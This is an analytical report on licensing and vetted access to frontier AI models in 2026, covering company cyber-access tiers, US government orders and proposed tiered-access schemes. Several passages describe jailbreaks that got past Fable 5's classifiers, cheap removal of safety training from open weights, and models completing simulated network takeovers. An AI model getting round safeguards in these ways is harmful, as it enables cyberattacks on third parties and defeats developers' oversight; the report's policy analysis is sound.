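# Licensing access to frontier AI by certificate: fairness, proportionality and the burden of justification

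## What a certificate gate is and where it can be placed

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. During 2026, several of their makers restricted some of these models' capabilities to users who had passed a vetting procedure. Helton describes one such procedure in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, when it refused a request as prohibited cyber content. The refusal notice linked to a form for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and named an older Claude model to switch to if the refusals continued. He registered, and a few days later Anthropic approved him for "dual-use" security work, which can serve attackers as well as defenders, but not for such things as writing ransomware.

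Helton presumably knew no more about security after those few days than before, but he had approval from the body entitled to give it. A certificate gate is a rule that requires such approval by forbidding an activity (training, releasing or using a model) until a named body certifies that the applicant has passed a test or vetting. A company or government programme that opens restricted capabilities only to vetted users is usually called trusted access.

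### Certification and licensing

The word "certificate" makes a certificate gate sound milder than it is. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) distinguished three degrees of state control over an occupation. Under registration, practitioners must join an official list that is open to anyone willing to sign. His example is taxi drivers, whom a robbed passenger can identify by number. Under certification, an agency vouches for a person's skill, but people without a certificate may do the same work. Under licensing, anyone who practises without the authority's permission risks a fine or jail.

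Friedman's example of certification is accountancy. In most American states at the time, anyone could keep books for a fee, but only people who had passed an examination could call themselves certified public accountants. But many states were reserving more and more tasks for certified accountants, and Friedman pointed out that for those tasks the arrangement was licensing. Even if the examination stayed the same, the certificate changed from information that clients could use or ignore into legal permission to do the work.

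If the standards for an optional certificate are needlessly high and too few people pass, the price of certified work rises and customers can go to uncertified people instead. That possibility helps keep the standards reasonable. A compulsory certificate removes this check, so people cannot avoid the effects of the certifier's mistakes or any self-interest.

By this standard certificate gates are licences, whether their operators speak of verification, approval or trust. But a gate that a company runs on its own account is a licence only for that company's products. Anthropic can neither fine nor jail anyone, and a user it refuses can try another firm's model, or an older one, as Helton's notice suggested. How much a refusal hurts therefore depends on how good the ungated alternatives are. Some procedures are lighter than a licence. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, individual developers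 who want to do risky security work with the company's models can verify their identity online, which looks closer to registration, while its most permissive models are available only by invitation.

Friedman thought certification could achieve nearly everything people wanted from licensing. If customers can't judge a plumber's competence, they can be told which plumbers have passed a test and left to choose. This answers only the argument from customers' ignorance. Friedman accepted that another argument had some force even for a liberal: an incompetent physician may start an epidemic and harm people who never hired him. The case for gates on frontier models rests mainly on this kind of harm to third parties. A label warning buyers that a model is good at cyberattacks would not protect the victim of an attack, who never chose to use the model. Friedman's preference for certification therefore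 does not carry over to AI without further argument, though his demand that someone weigh the advantages and disadvantages still applies.

### Compute, release and use

A compute gate controls the chips or computing power that a developer needs to train or run a model. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists proposals to license the development of models and the operation of large data centres. Before training there is no model to test, so the examiner can judge only the plan and the applicant. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) therefore expect an approval scheme to make developers argue that a model will be safe to release before they begin to develop it.

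The law already uses thresholds of computing power, which impose duties on developers who cross them. Such a threshold is a gate only if the developer must also stop and wait for a decision. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations poses systemic risk. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>.

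A release gate controls whether a developer may offer a finished model to others. Its fullest form is what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes the next step and uses the results to decide whether it may. Without the veto, the gate becomes a disclosure rule like the 2023 order, which had developers report test results. A regulator that could not require tests could still keep firms out, but would have no test results to base its decisions on. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the power to require tests and the power to refuse approval reinforce each other: firms test as the regulator prescribes because their next product depends on it, and the regulator can prescribe how to test because it controls entry.

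"Release" also covers more than one act. Mark and Scher treat publishing a model's weights, its trained parameters, separately from offering access through an API, an interface to a model that stays on the developer's servers. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. A regulator could, without contradiction, approve a model for hosted use and forbid its developer to publish the weights.

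A user gate controls who may use a model, or one of its capabilities, and it is the kind that Helton met. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the reasoning: the skills with which a security team finds and mends a flaw also help an attacker exploit it, so the company's generally available models block most cyber work and vetted customers get fewer blocks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the tiers:

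- Defense Access covers the investigation of incidents and the analysis of malware and vulnerabilities. Security teams can have it, and so can open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Anthropic aims to answer within a few days.
- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the customer has authority to test. Review may take a few weeks. Individual researchers cannot at present have it, whatever their record.
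- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and goes to a small number of organisations with authority to test such things as power grids, flight systems and interbank networks. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

Most participants also let Anthropic keep their data, so that it can watch for misuse.

| Gate | Who applies | What the examiner looks at | Who decides | Who stays outside |
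|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute gate | Developers and data-centre operators | The planned computing, the applicant's precautions and safety argument | In most proposals, a government agency | Developers who cannot get a permit for large-scale computing |
| Release gate | The developer of a finished model | Test results for that model and its safeguards | A regulator or other government body | Developers who fail the tests or cannot afford them; their customers, while the review lasts |
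| User gate | The person or organisation that wants to use the model | Identity, employer, type of work, track record | The developer, the government or both | People without an eligible employer or record; foreigners, where nationality counts |

The entries in the "who decides" column are less settled than they look. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to roughly 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved, and said it did not want this to become the long-term default. This was both a release gate and a user gate, since the government slowed the launch by choosing the customers. A government list does not guarantee clear criteria either. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports uncertainty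 about how companies get into the "trusted partner" programme, which gives early access to new models. Toh and Jain would have independent evaluation bodies decide, arguing that developers who sort their own models lack outside verification and that statutory thresholds are slow and coarse.

Mark and Scher take templates for these gates from three American agencies that regulate older industries. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then separately approves the manufacture of duplicates, which suggests approving a model first and its copies afterwards. The Food and Drug Administration reviews a drug in stages from laboratory to market and monitors it once it is on sale, which suggests checkpoints throughout a model's development. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, which suggests a compute gate followed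 by a release gate.

### What an evaluation can certify

Each of those agencies examines a fairly fixed object, but an evaluation of an AI model covers one version, with the safeguards it had at the time, for the dangers the testers thought to test.

Anthropic's own figures, as Help Net Security reports them, show how much the safeguards count. The company ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a test of whether a model can plan and carry out cyber operations in many steps, with five attempts at each of ten challenges. Under the safeguards that an unvetted customer meets, all 50 attempts ended at the first prompt. Under Defense Access the safeguards interrupted 46 and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access nothing interrupted the model and it completed 34. The model was the same throughout, so a certificate that named Opus 5.5 but left out the safeguards would leave open whether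 the thing it certified can complete 34 of these attacks or none. (The four successes say little about how well Defense Access serves defenders. The benchmark consists of attack operations, and that tier exists for other work.)

The version matters for a similar reason. An aircraft factory is allowed to produce duplicates because each follows the approved design, and a model on its developer's servers is in much the same position. Someone who downloads the weights can change them, which creates a new design that nobody has examined. Toh and Jain collect the evidence that this is easy. One team stripped the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing, and another needed about a hundred examples for a comparable attack. A third team removed a closed model's protections through the fine-tuning service its provider sold, but in that case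 the provider can notice and withdraw access. These experiments used models several generations old, and newer safeguards may cost more to strip, but an altered copy would still not be the model that was examined. Toh and Jain therefore want a test of whether safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them, which is the condition that matters for an open-weight model.

Passing a certificate's tests is evidence about the dangers tested for, but only weak evidence about other dangers. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug regulators mostly know where to look. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and decades of research have produced measurements and probabilities for liver damage. For frontier models, they see something closer to Knightian uncertainty, in which one cannot put probabilities on the outcomes, and they add that it is hard even to say what the regulated product is. OpenAI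 conceded part of this when it judged that Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold but might carry unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools.

A user's certificate records who the applicant is, whom they work for and what they have done, but it cannot cover what they will do later. That is presumably why Anthropic combines vetting with monitoring.

### Three divisions, and one that gates do not cause

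Compute and release gates divide developers into those with a permit, who may train and sell models, and those without, who must stay below the threshold or leave the field. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best where there are few firms to watch. If they are right, a regulator has some reason to be comfortable with a small industry. User gates divide users. For example, Anthropic's Red Team tier admits a security-testing firm but refuses an equally able person who works alone.

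The division between countries can arise at any of the gates, because it depends on whose nationality the gatekeeper counts. In *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic had given about 200 organisations a preview of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, when the US Commerce Department told it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Some early testers kept the preview, among them the industrial-security firm Dragos, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost out. Constantin concludes that the export rule, not merit, decided who kept access. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for danger, had a similar experience in September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director wrote to a parliamentary committee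 that Anthropic had let no organisation outside the United States have its Mythos 5.1 model at release. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so its competence can hardly have been the obstacle. A foreign agency has no way to qualify comparable to the record of reported vulnerabilities that an individual can build up.

None of these divisions yet amounts to stratification, a lasting division into groups whose unequal access carries over into unequal income, security or power. Helton's exclusion, for example, lasted a few days.

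People also lack access to frontier models for reasons unrelated to certificates. In May 2026, while a handful of the largest American banks were using Mythos to search their systems for flaws, Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) found that cost and a lack of processing power held smaller banks back. The preview cost $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output, five times the price of Anthropic's best widely available model. The large banks passed on some of what they learned. If everyone received a certificate tomorrow, the lone security researcher would gain access, but a small bank without the money or the machines still would not.

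The test does not always give such a clear answer. Anthropic's help page says its verification programme is open only to paying customers, so an applicant must pay before he can seek verification. Mike Krieger, one of the company's leaders, told Reuters that it had weighed safety as well as business needs in setting its prices, so price may also be limiting access as a gate would. The company also promised $100 million in usage credits to its Mythos customers, so those it admitted paid less as well.

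## How access to frontier models was restricted in 2026

Companies were restricting releases well before 2026. In 2019 OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in stages and shared it early with chosen partners, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. In 2026 the companies again acted before the government did. The US government was first a consultant, then issued an order and a prohibition, and by July, by some accounts, was approving the companies' lists of customers.

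### The companies' lists, April to June

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains this decision by reporting that the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times.

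Access went to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic chose them, mainly for the importance of their software. It needed no authority beyond owning the model, though it was also in talks with US officials. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements.

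Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). One of the few names to become public was ENISA, the first EU agency to get access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). In the same June announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so it did not regard the roughly 200 organisations on its list as everyone who deserved access.

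OpenAI relied more on applications. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which it described as a framework based on identity and trust, governed the use of its GPT-5.5 model for security work. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.5 under this programme to most security teams, rather than GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version optimised for security work. By June the company had gathered its security offerings under the name Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists, besides the access programme, a software agent that finds and patches flaws, a project to repair open-source software, and a scheme that lets approved firms such as Cloudflare and Cisco build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products. Through this last scheme, a Cisco customer can benefit from a capability without passing any vetting.

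The government still had a limited role in May, when large technology companies agreed to let officials examine new models before release. The agreement broadened arrangements that the Biden administration had made with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, officials were not blocking releases, though the reviews could influence how and when a model reached the public.

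### The executive order of 2 June

The White House nearly signed a more formal scheme that same month. It had invited AI executives to the event when it abruptly postponed a draft order, as Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported. President Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a procedure with these parts:

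1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals-intelligence agency, decides which models cross it and so become "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building would count as covered.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
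4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who get early access.

The 30 days come before release to the partners. A developer that took every step would go through a government period and then a partner period before general sale, and the order sets no limit on the partner period. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only for its knowledge of biology.

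Section 3 of the order does not, by its own terms, create a certificate requirement. A model cannot fail, because crossing the threshold forbids nothing, and a developer that never asks breaks no rule. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but it does not limit their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves.

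Another provision of the order is meant to widen access. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. In May, cost and limited computing power had kept institutions like these from using Mythos.

Because the threshold is classified, a developer cannot work out from public documents whether its model crosses it. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, a published statute that sets out the EU AI Office's powers to demand information and evaluate models. There is a case for some secrecy about the test itself, since a benchmark that nobody outside has seen is harder to game. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, told Axios (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026) that laboratories could try to game regulatory benchmarks.

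### The Commerce directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was available to the general public with strong safeguards, mainly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect requests about topics such as cybersecurity or biology and redirect them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which did not have the cybersecurity safeguards, was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a group Anthropic planned to expand in consultation with the US government.

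Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordering it to cut off foreign nationals, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. The order relied on export controls, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers and which can treat giving technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

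On the criterion the models had failed, RUSI quotes the letter's concern for "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, and mentions a disagreement over a security flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no specifics. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out what the company learned in the following weeks. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

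Anthropic replied that this gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight other models it tried on the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but it tested the right thing, because withdrawing Fable 5 from the market protects nobody from an attack that other models on sale can carry out equally well.

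The department may, however, have been worried about a wider problem. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with safeguards, so a method that defeated the safeguards in general would give the public access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said that nobody had found such a "universal jailbreak", but that someone probably would eventually. At launch, it had disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during brief testing. Amazon's finding was much narrower, but an official who saw a breach within days of release had some reason to fear further breaches.

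The government relaxed the directive in two steps. On 26 June it approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which Sobhan (2026) describes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day, but Anthropic still had to settle wider access to Mythos 5 with the government.

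By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If they judged the old safeguards strong too, the new classifier is unlikely to be the whole reason for the decision to lift the controls. Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw and Sobhan summarises, based the decision on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and address them, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke those promises.

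The episode also led Anthropic to propose the criterion that had been missing. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others it began to draft a scale for the severity of a jailbreak, with four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can others find it?

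Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the scale's first criterion. The regulated side proposed the scale, and Lutnick's conditions, as reported, do not commit the department to using it.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 series, of which Sol is the most capable model, on the day the government let some American firms use Mythos 5 again. It had meant to release the series openly, but at the government's request it began with what it called "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reports that the 20 or so partners got access through Amazon's cloud service.

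Accounts differ on what the government did with the names. OpenAI's wording could mean that officials only received the list. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government had approved each partner individually, which agrees with the Los Angeles Times' account of Trump-approved customers. Nobody published a criterion for getting onto the list, and the public accounts mention no legal order behind the request. The framework that the June order called for did not exist yet, although the order was meant to lead to a jointly chosen set of early partners.

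The scope of the preview is odd if the concern was dangerous capability. It covered all three models in the series, including Luna, the cheapest, and Terra, which OpenAI compared in performance to GPT-5.5, a model already on sale. A capability threshold set just above the models then on the market would presumably not have covered Terra. The restriction seems to have applied to everything in the launch, perhaps because holding back the whole launch was simpler than holding back parts of it.

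On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the series broadly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* dates the practice of government approval for releases to that report.

A week and a half later the government's role seemed to grow again. CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary, which CNBC's two unnamed sources disputed. Quartz (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse that would have authority over access. The June order had provided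 for a clearinghouse, but one that coordinated the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, so authority over who may use a model would have to come from somewhere else.

### The August framework

On 4 August, three days after the order's deadline, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others at the White House to go through the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that day that the White House did not plan to publish it and that participation was voluntary. By 6 August, according to Fortune (2026), the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. The public still did not know which models it covered, where the thresholds lay or who the trusted partners were. Without these facts, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework only adds detail to the June order or gives the government a veto that the order had disclaimed.

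### The written tiers of the autumn

The companies' own programmes became more explicit, but the government's did not. On 6 October Anthropic replaced its single-level Cyber Verification Program with the three tiers described earlier and moved the members of Project Glasswing into the highest, Specialized Access. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* lists what applicants must prove. For Defense Access, an individual must show a government identity document, and an organisation must give its registration details and attest to basic security measures. A security-testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs one credential in its own name, such as a recent credit for reporting a listed vulnerability, membership of the international forum of incident-response teams, or a recognised testing accreditation.

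A smaller firm without any of those can substitute a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference. Red Team applicants must also attest to background checks and company-controlled devices. Up to 75 people in an approved organisation may use Red Team Access, and 25 may use Specialized Access. A refused applicant may reapply after seven days.

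This is the closest anyone came in 2026 to attaching a published examination to a frontier model, but it still leaves Anthropic a good deal of room to decide who gets access. Matching a description does not guarantee approval, and the company may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The criteria for Specialized Access are looser still, since Anthropic lists no credentials for it and asks applicants to show what they cannot do in the tier below.

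OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers. Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and individuals aged 18 or over can apply for it. Red covers authorised attacks on one's own systems and research into vulnerabilities, and only approved businesses can get it, apart from a few exceptions for individuals. OpenAI names the factors it weighs (identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity generally), but no list of documents that would satisfy it. A purchase or contract does not guarantee approval. As the company's help page stood at the end of November, the tiers opened the following:

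| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also holds Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
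| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a further approval |

OpenAI let ordinary customers use GPT-6 Astra but did not relax its safeguards for them. As the table shows, a lone researcher with Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from either Astra model, so his certificate will help him less as newer models replace older ones, unless OpenAI changes the rule.

### Was it licensing?

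A certificate gate needs both a prohibition and a test. Most of the steps of 2026 had one or the other.

| Step | What happened without approval | Test or criterion | Kind of gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic did not supply the model | Importance of the organisation's software; security requirements | Company's discretionary choice |
| Order of 2 June | Nothing | Classified cyber benchmark | No gate on its face |
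| Directive of 12 June | Export law forbade access by foreign nationals | None published | Legal prohibition, lifted at discretion |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June to July | OpenAI held the models back at the government's request | None published | Discretionary approval |
| August framework | Not public; officially nothing | Not public | Cannot be classified |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's tiers, autumn | Stronger safeguards, or no access to special cyber models | Listed evidence (Anthropic); general factors (OpenAI) | Closest to a certificate gate, run by companies |

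The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to a "de facto licensing system", though no single step does. In its view, the administration now sets the standards, picks the early users and decides when models are released, without explicit authority from Congress. It also argues that the directive against Anthropic acts as a threat behind every later request, so OpenAI's consent two weeks afterwards was voluntary in name only. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate in itself.

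The government says that no licensing exists. The June order disclaims it, and the White House described both the July arrangements and the August framework as voluntary. It presented the June directive as a response to a particular security risk, and withdrew the directive once Anthropic had made commitments. The government has the stronger legal argument. The think tank calls the directive a stark contradiction of the order's disclaimer, but the government can require a licence under export law without contradicting its promise that section 3 creates none.

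"De facto", however, is a claim about what would happen to a developer that refused, and there is little evidence either way. The think tank's article cites no company that declined a pre-release review and suffered for it. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch, so the directive was not a punishment for staying out. The clearest case of a refusal with consequences is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, after which the department designated the company a "supply chain risk". That dispute was about a contract, not a pre-release review, but other developers have probably drawn a lesson from it. Developers may also agree to reviews without being threatened, since RUSI points out that a company on good terms with the security agencies can expect an advantage in winning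 government contracts.

Anthropic's cooperation on future models was among the conditions on which Lutnick lifted the controls, and he reserved the power to reimpose them if the company failed to keep its commitments. OpenAI or Google could in principle decline a pre-release review, but for Anthropic the review is therefore close to a licence condition.

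## The case for admitting only the certified

Supporters of certificate gates start from a difference in cost. In 2023, training the most advanced models already cost tens of millions of dollars, while running a finished one cost vastly less. Far more people can therefore afford to misuse a frontier model than to build one, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023).

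A few malicious users may be enough to do great harm. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute set Mythos Preview to attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The network had no active defenders, so the result is better evidence about an organisation without security staff than about a large bank. Still, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it used to take a skilled researcher weeks.

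The other premise is that a developer has more control after release if it keeps the model on its own servers. According to Toh and Jain, it can then monitor and limit use, withdraw accounts, investigate abuse, repair safeguards or retire the model. Anthropic used two of these options in June 2026, when it switched Fable 5 off for everyone and later brought it back with a stronger classifier. It could have done neither if it had published the weights, because people can cheaply strip the safeguards from published weights and the developer cannot recall the copies.

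A gatekeeper who wrongly refuses access can grant it later, but a developer who wrongly publishes a dangerous model can't take it back. This argument is strongest against publishing weights and weaker against hosted access, which the provider can always withdraw. A critic may ask why monitoring hosted access would not be enough without vetting. The best reply is that monitoring needs vetting to be effective. A banned anonymous user can open another account, whereas a user who had to prove his identity and employer can't return so easily. Some attacks also finish before anyone reviews the logs.

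Vetting users has a poor record when the developer does not keep control of the model's weights. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week a single leak had put them on several public websites, where anyone could download them without Meta's approval.

### The 2023 licensing proposals

Anderljung and colleagues, who included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, described three problems that make frontier models hard to regulate. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and capabilities spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. Rules for particular uses, such as medicine or banking, would miss much of this danger because criminals and hostile states do not seek a regulator's approval before using a model.

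Their paper therefore considered two licences. With a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that a model met safety standards before offering it widely, much as a drug company must before selling a drug. A development licence would apply earlier, and could require security against theft and a risk assessment before training. The earlier check is needed because thieves can steal a model before its release, and developers use new models internally, sometimes without intending to sell them. Some other fields already license research. American law requires a special certificate to fly an experimental aircraft, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, screen their staff and accept inspections.

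Anderljung and colleagues set two conditions for any licence: evidence of possible large-scale harm, and signs that other forms of regulation would be inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. The evidence on Mythos partly meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet because it requires comparing licensing with milder measures.

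Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley were less cautious. The outline of a law that Blumenthal's office published in 2023 named GPT-4, a model already on sale, as an example of what it would cover, along with models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Developers would register with an independent oversight body, but this was more than registration in Friedman's sense because they would also have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would guard against its capture by the industry.

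Both proposals license developers and leave open which members of the public may use a licensed model. The senators wanted export controls to keep advanced models from China, Russia and other adversaries, but within the United States a licensed developer could presumably sell to anyone.

### Three tiers and four axes

Toh and Jain take up the question of users. Their principle is that access should become narrower and more conditional as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase, and wider as its developer demonstrates its safety. They propose three tiers:

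- Tier 1, AI for Learning, is for students, teachers and the curious. Its systems are deliberately limited in capability. Anyone may use them anonymously, and open weights are appropriate.
- Tier 2, AI for Exploration, is for research, development and ordinary business. Its systems are capable but below the frontier. Users may have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring, with stricter conditions for more capable systems.
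- Tier 3, Full-Scale Frontier AI, is for the most capable systems and for work in such fields as defence, aviation and critical infrastructure. Vetted organisations get access through the provider's servers, the provider logs their use, and nobody may publish the weights.

A regulator would place each system in a tier by rating it on four axes. For *capability*, it would consider training compute, benchmark scores and tests for dangerous abilities. Those tests would count most at the border between Tiers 2 and 3. *Autonomy* has five levels, from 0, where a system only answers prompts, to 4, where it can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. *Domain consequence* is how much damage an error or misuse would do in the field where people use the system. *Usage and safety* combines the developer's declared purpose with evidence that the safeguards work.

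The highest rating decides. If T<sub>C</sub>, T<sub>A</sub>, T<sub>D</sub> and T<sub>S</sub> are the tiers that the four axes indicate, the system's tier is

T = max(T<sub>C</sub>, T<sub>A</sub>, T<sub>D</sub>, T<sub>S</sub>).

Suppose a university wants to offer its students a programming tutor that runs on a mid-range model. In one design, the tutor works for hours in a student's cloud account without asking permission, which is level 3 on the autonomy scale. In the other, the student must confirm each action, which is level 1.

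| Axis | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: below the frontier, but substantial | 2 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 1 |
| Domain consequence: classroom exercises | 1 | 1 |
| Usage and safety: declared for education, tests passed | 1 | 1 |
| **Resulting tier** | **3** | **2** |

(Toh and Jain write only that levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3. The ratings here are an illustration.)

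The first tutor is a Tier 3 system, so the university would need vetting and the provider would log what the students did. The second needs only the lighter Tier 2 conditions. Averaging the ratings would have given the first tutor 1.75, which rounds to Tier 2, because its harmless purpose would have offset its freedom to act. The maximum rule prevents this, so a developer cannot get a dangerous system into a lower tier by calling it educational.

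The same rule makes the scheme prone to excessive restriction, because one inflated rating is enough to put a system in too high a tier. If each axis independently overrated systems one time in twenty, a system that belonged in Tier 1 on all four would be placed too high about 19% of the time. Evidence of safety cannot correct this, since it widens access only within a tier. Missing evidence, however, can move a system to a higher tier provisionally.

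Toh and Jain also express the scheme as a limit on breadth of access, which runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download the system anonymously). The limit falls as capability, autonomy or consequence rises, and it reaches zero at a ceiling above which nobody should build the system. The curves in the paper are illustrative, so a regulator would have to choose the thresholds that determine how strict the rule is.

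### Differential access for defenders

Assessing only the system can miss what a particular user would do with it. Differential access, which its proponents worked out for cybersecurity in 2025, means arranging access so that defenders gain more than attackers. They criticise developers for asking how criminals might misuse a capability without also asking which defenders could safely adopt it. Blanket refusal creates what they call an offensive overhang, in which foreign intelligence services develop or steal a capability while the organisations they attack have never used anything like it.

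The developer first rates the model's skill in each area of cyber work from 0 (none) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The highest rating counts here too, so a model that rates 2 in one area and 5 in another is treated as a 5. The developer then uses one of three approaches or a mix of them.

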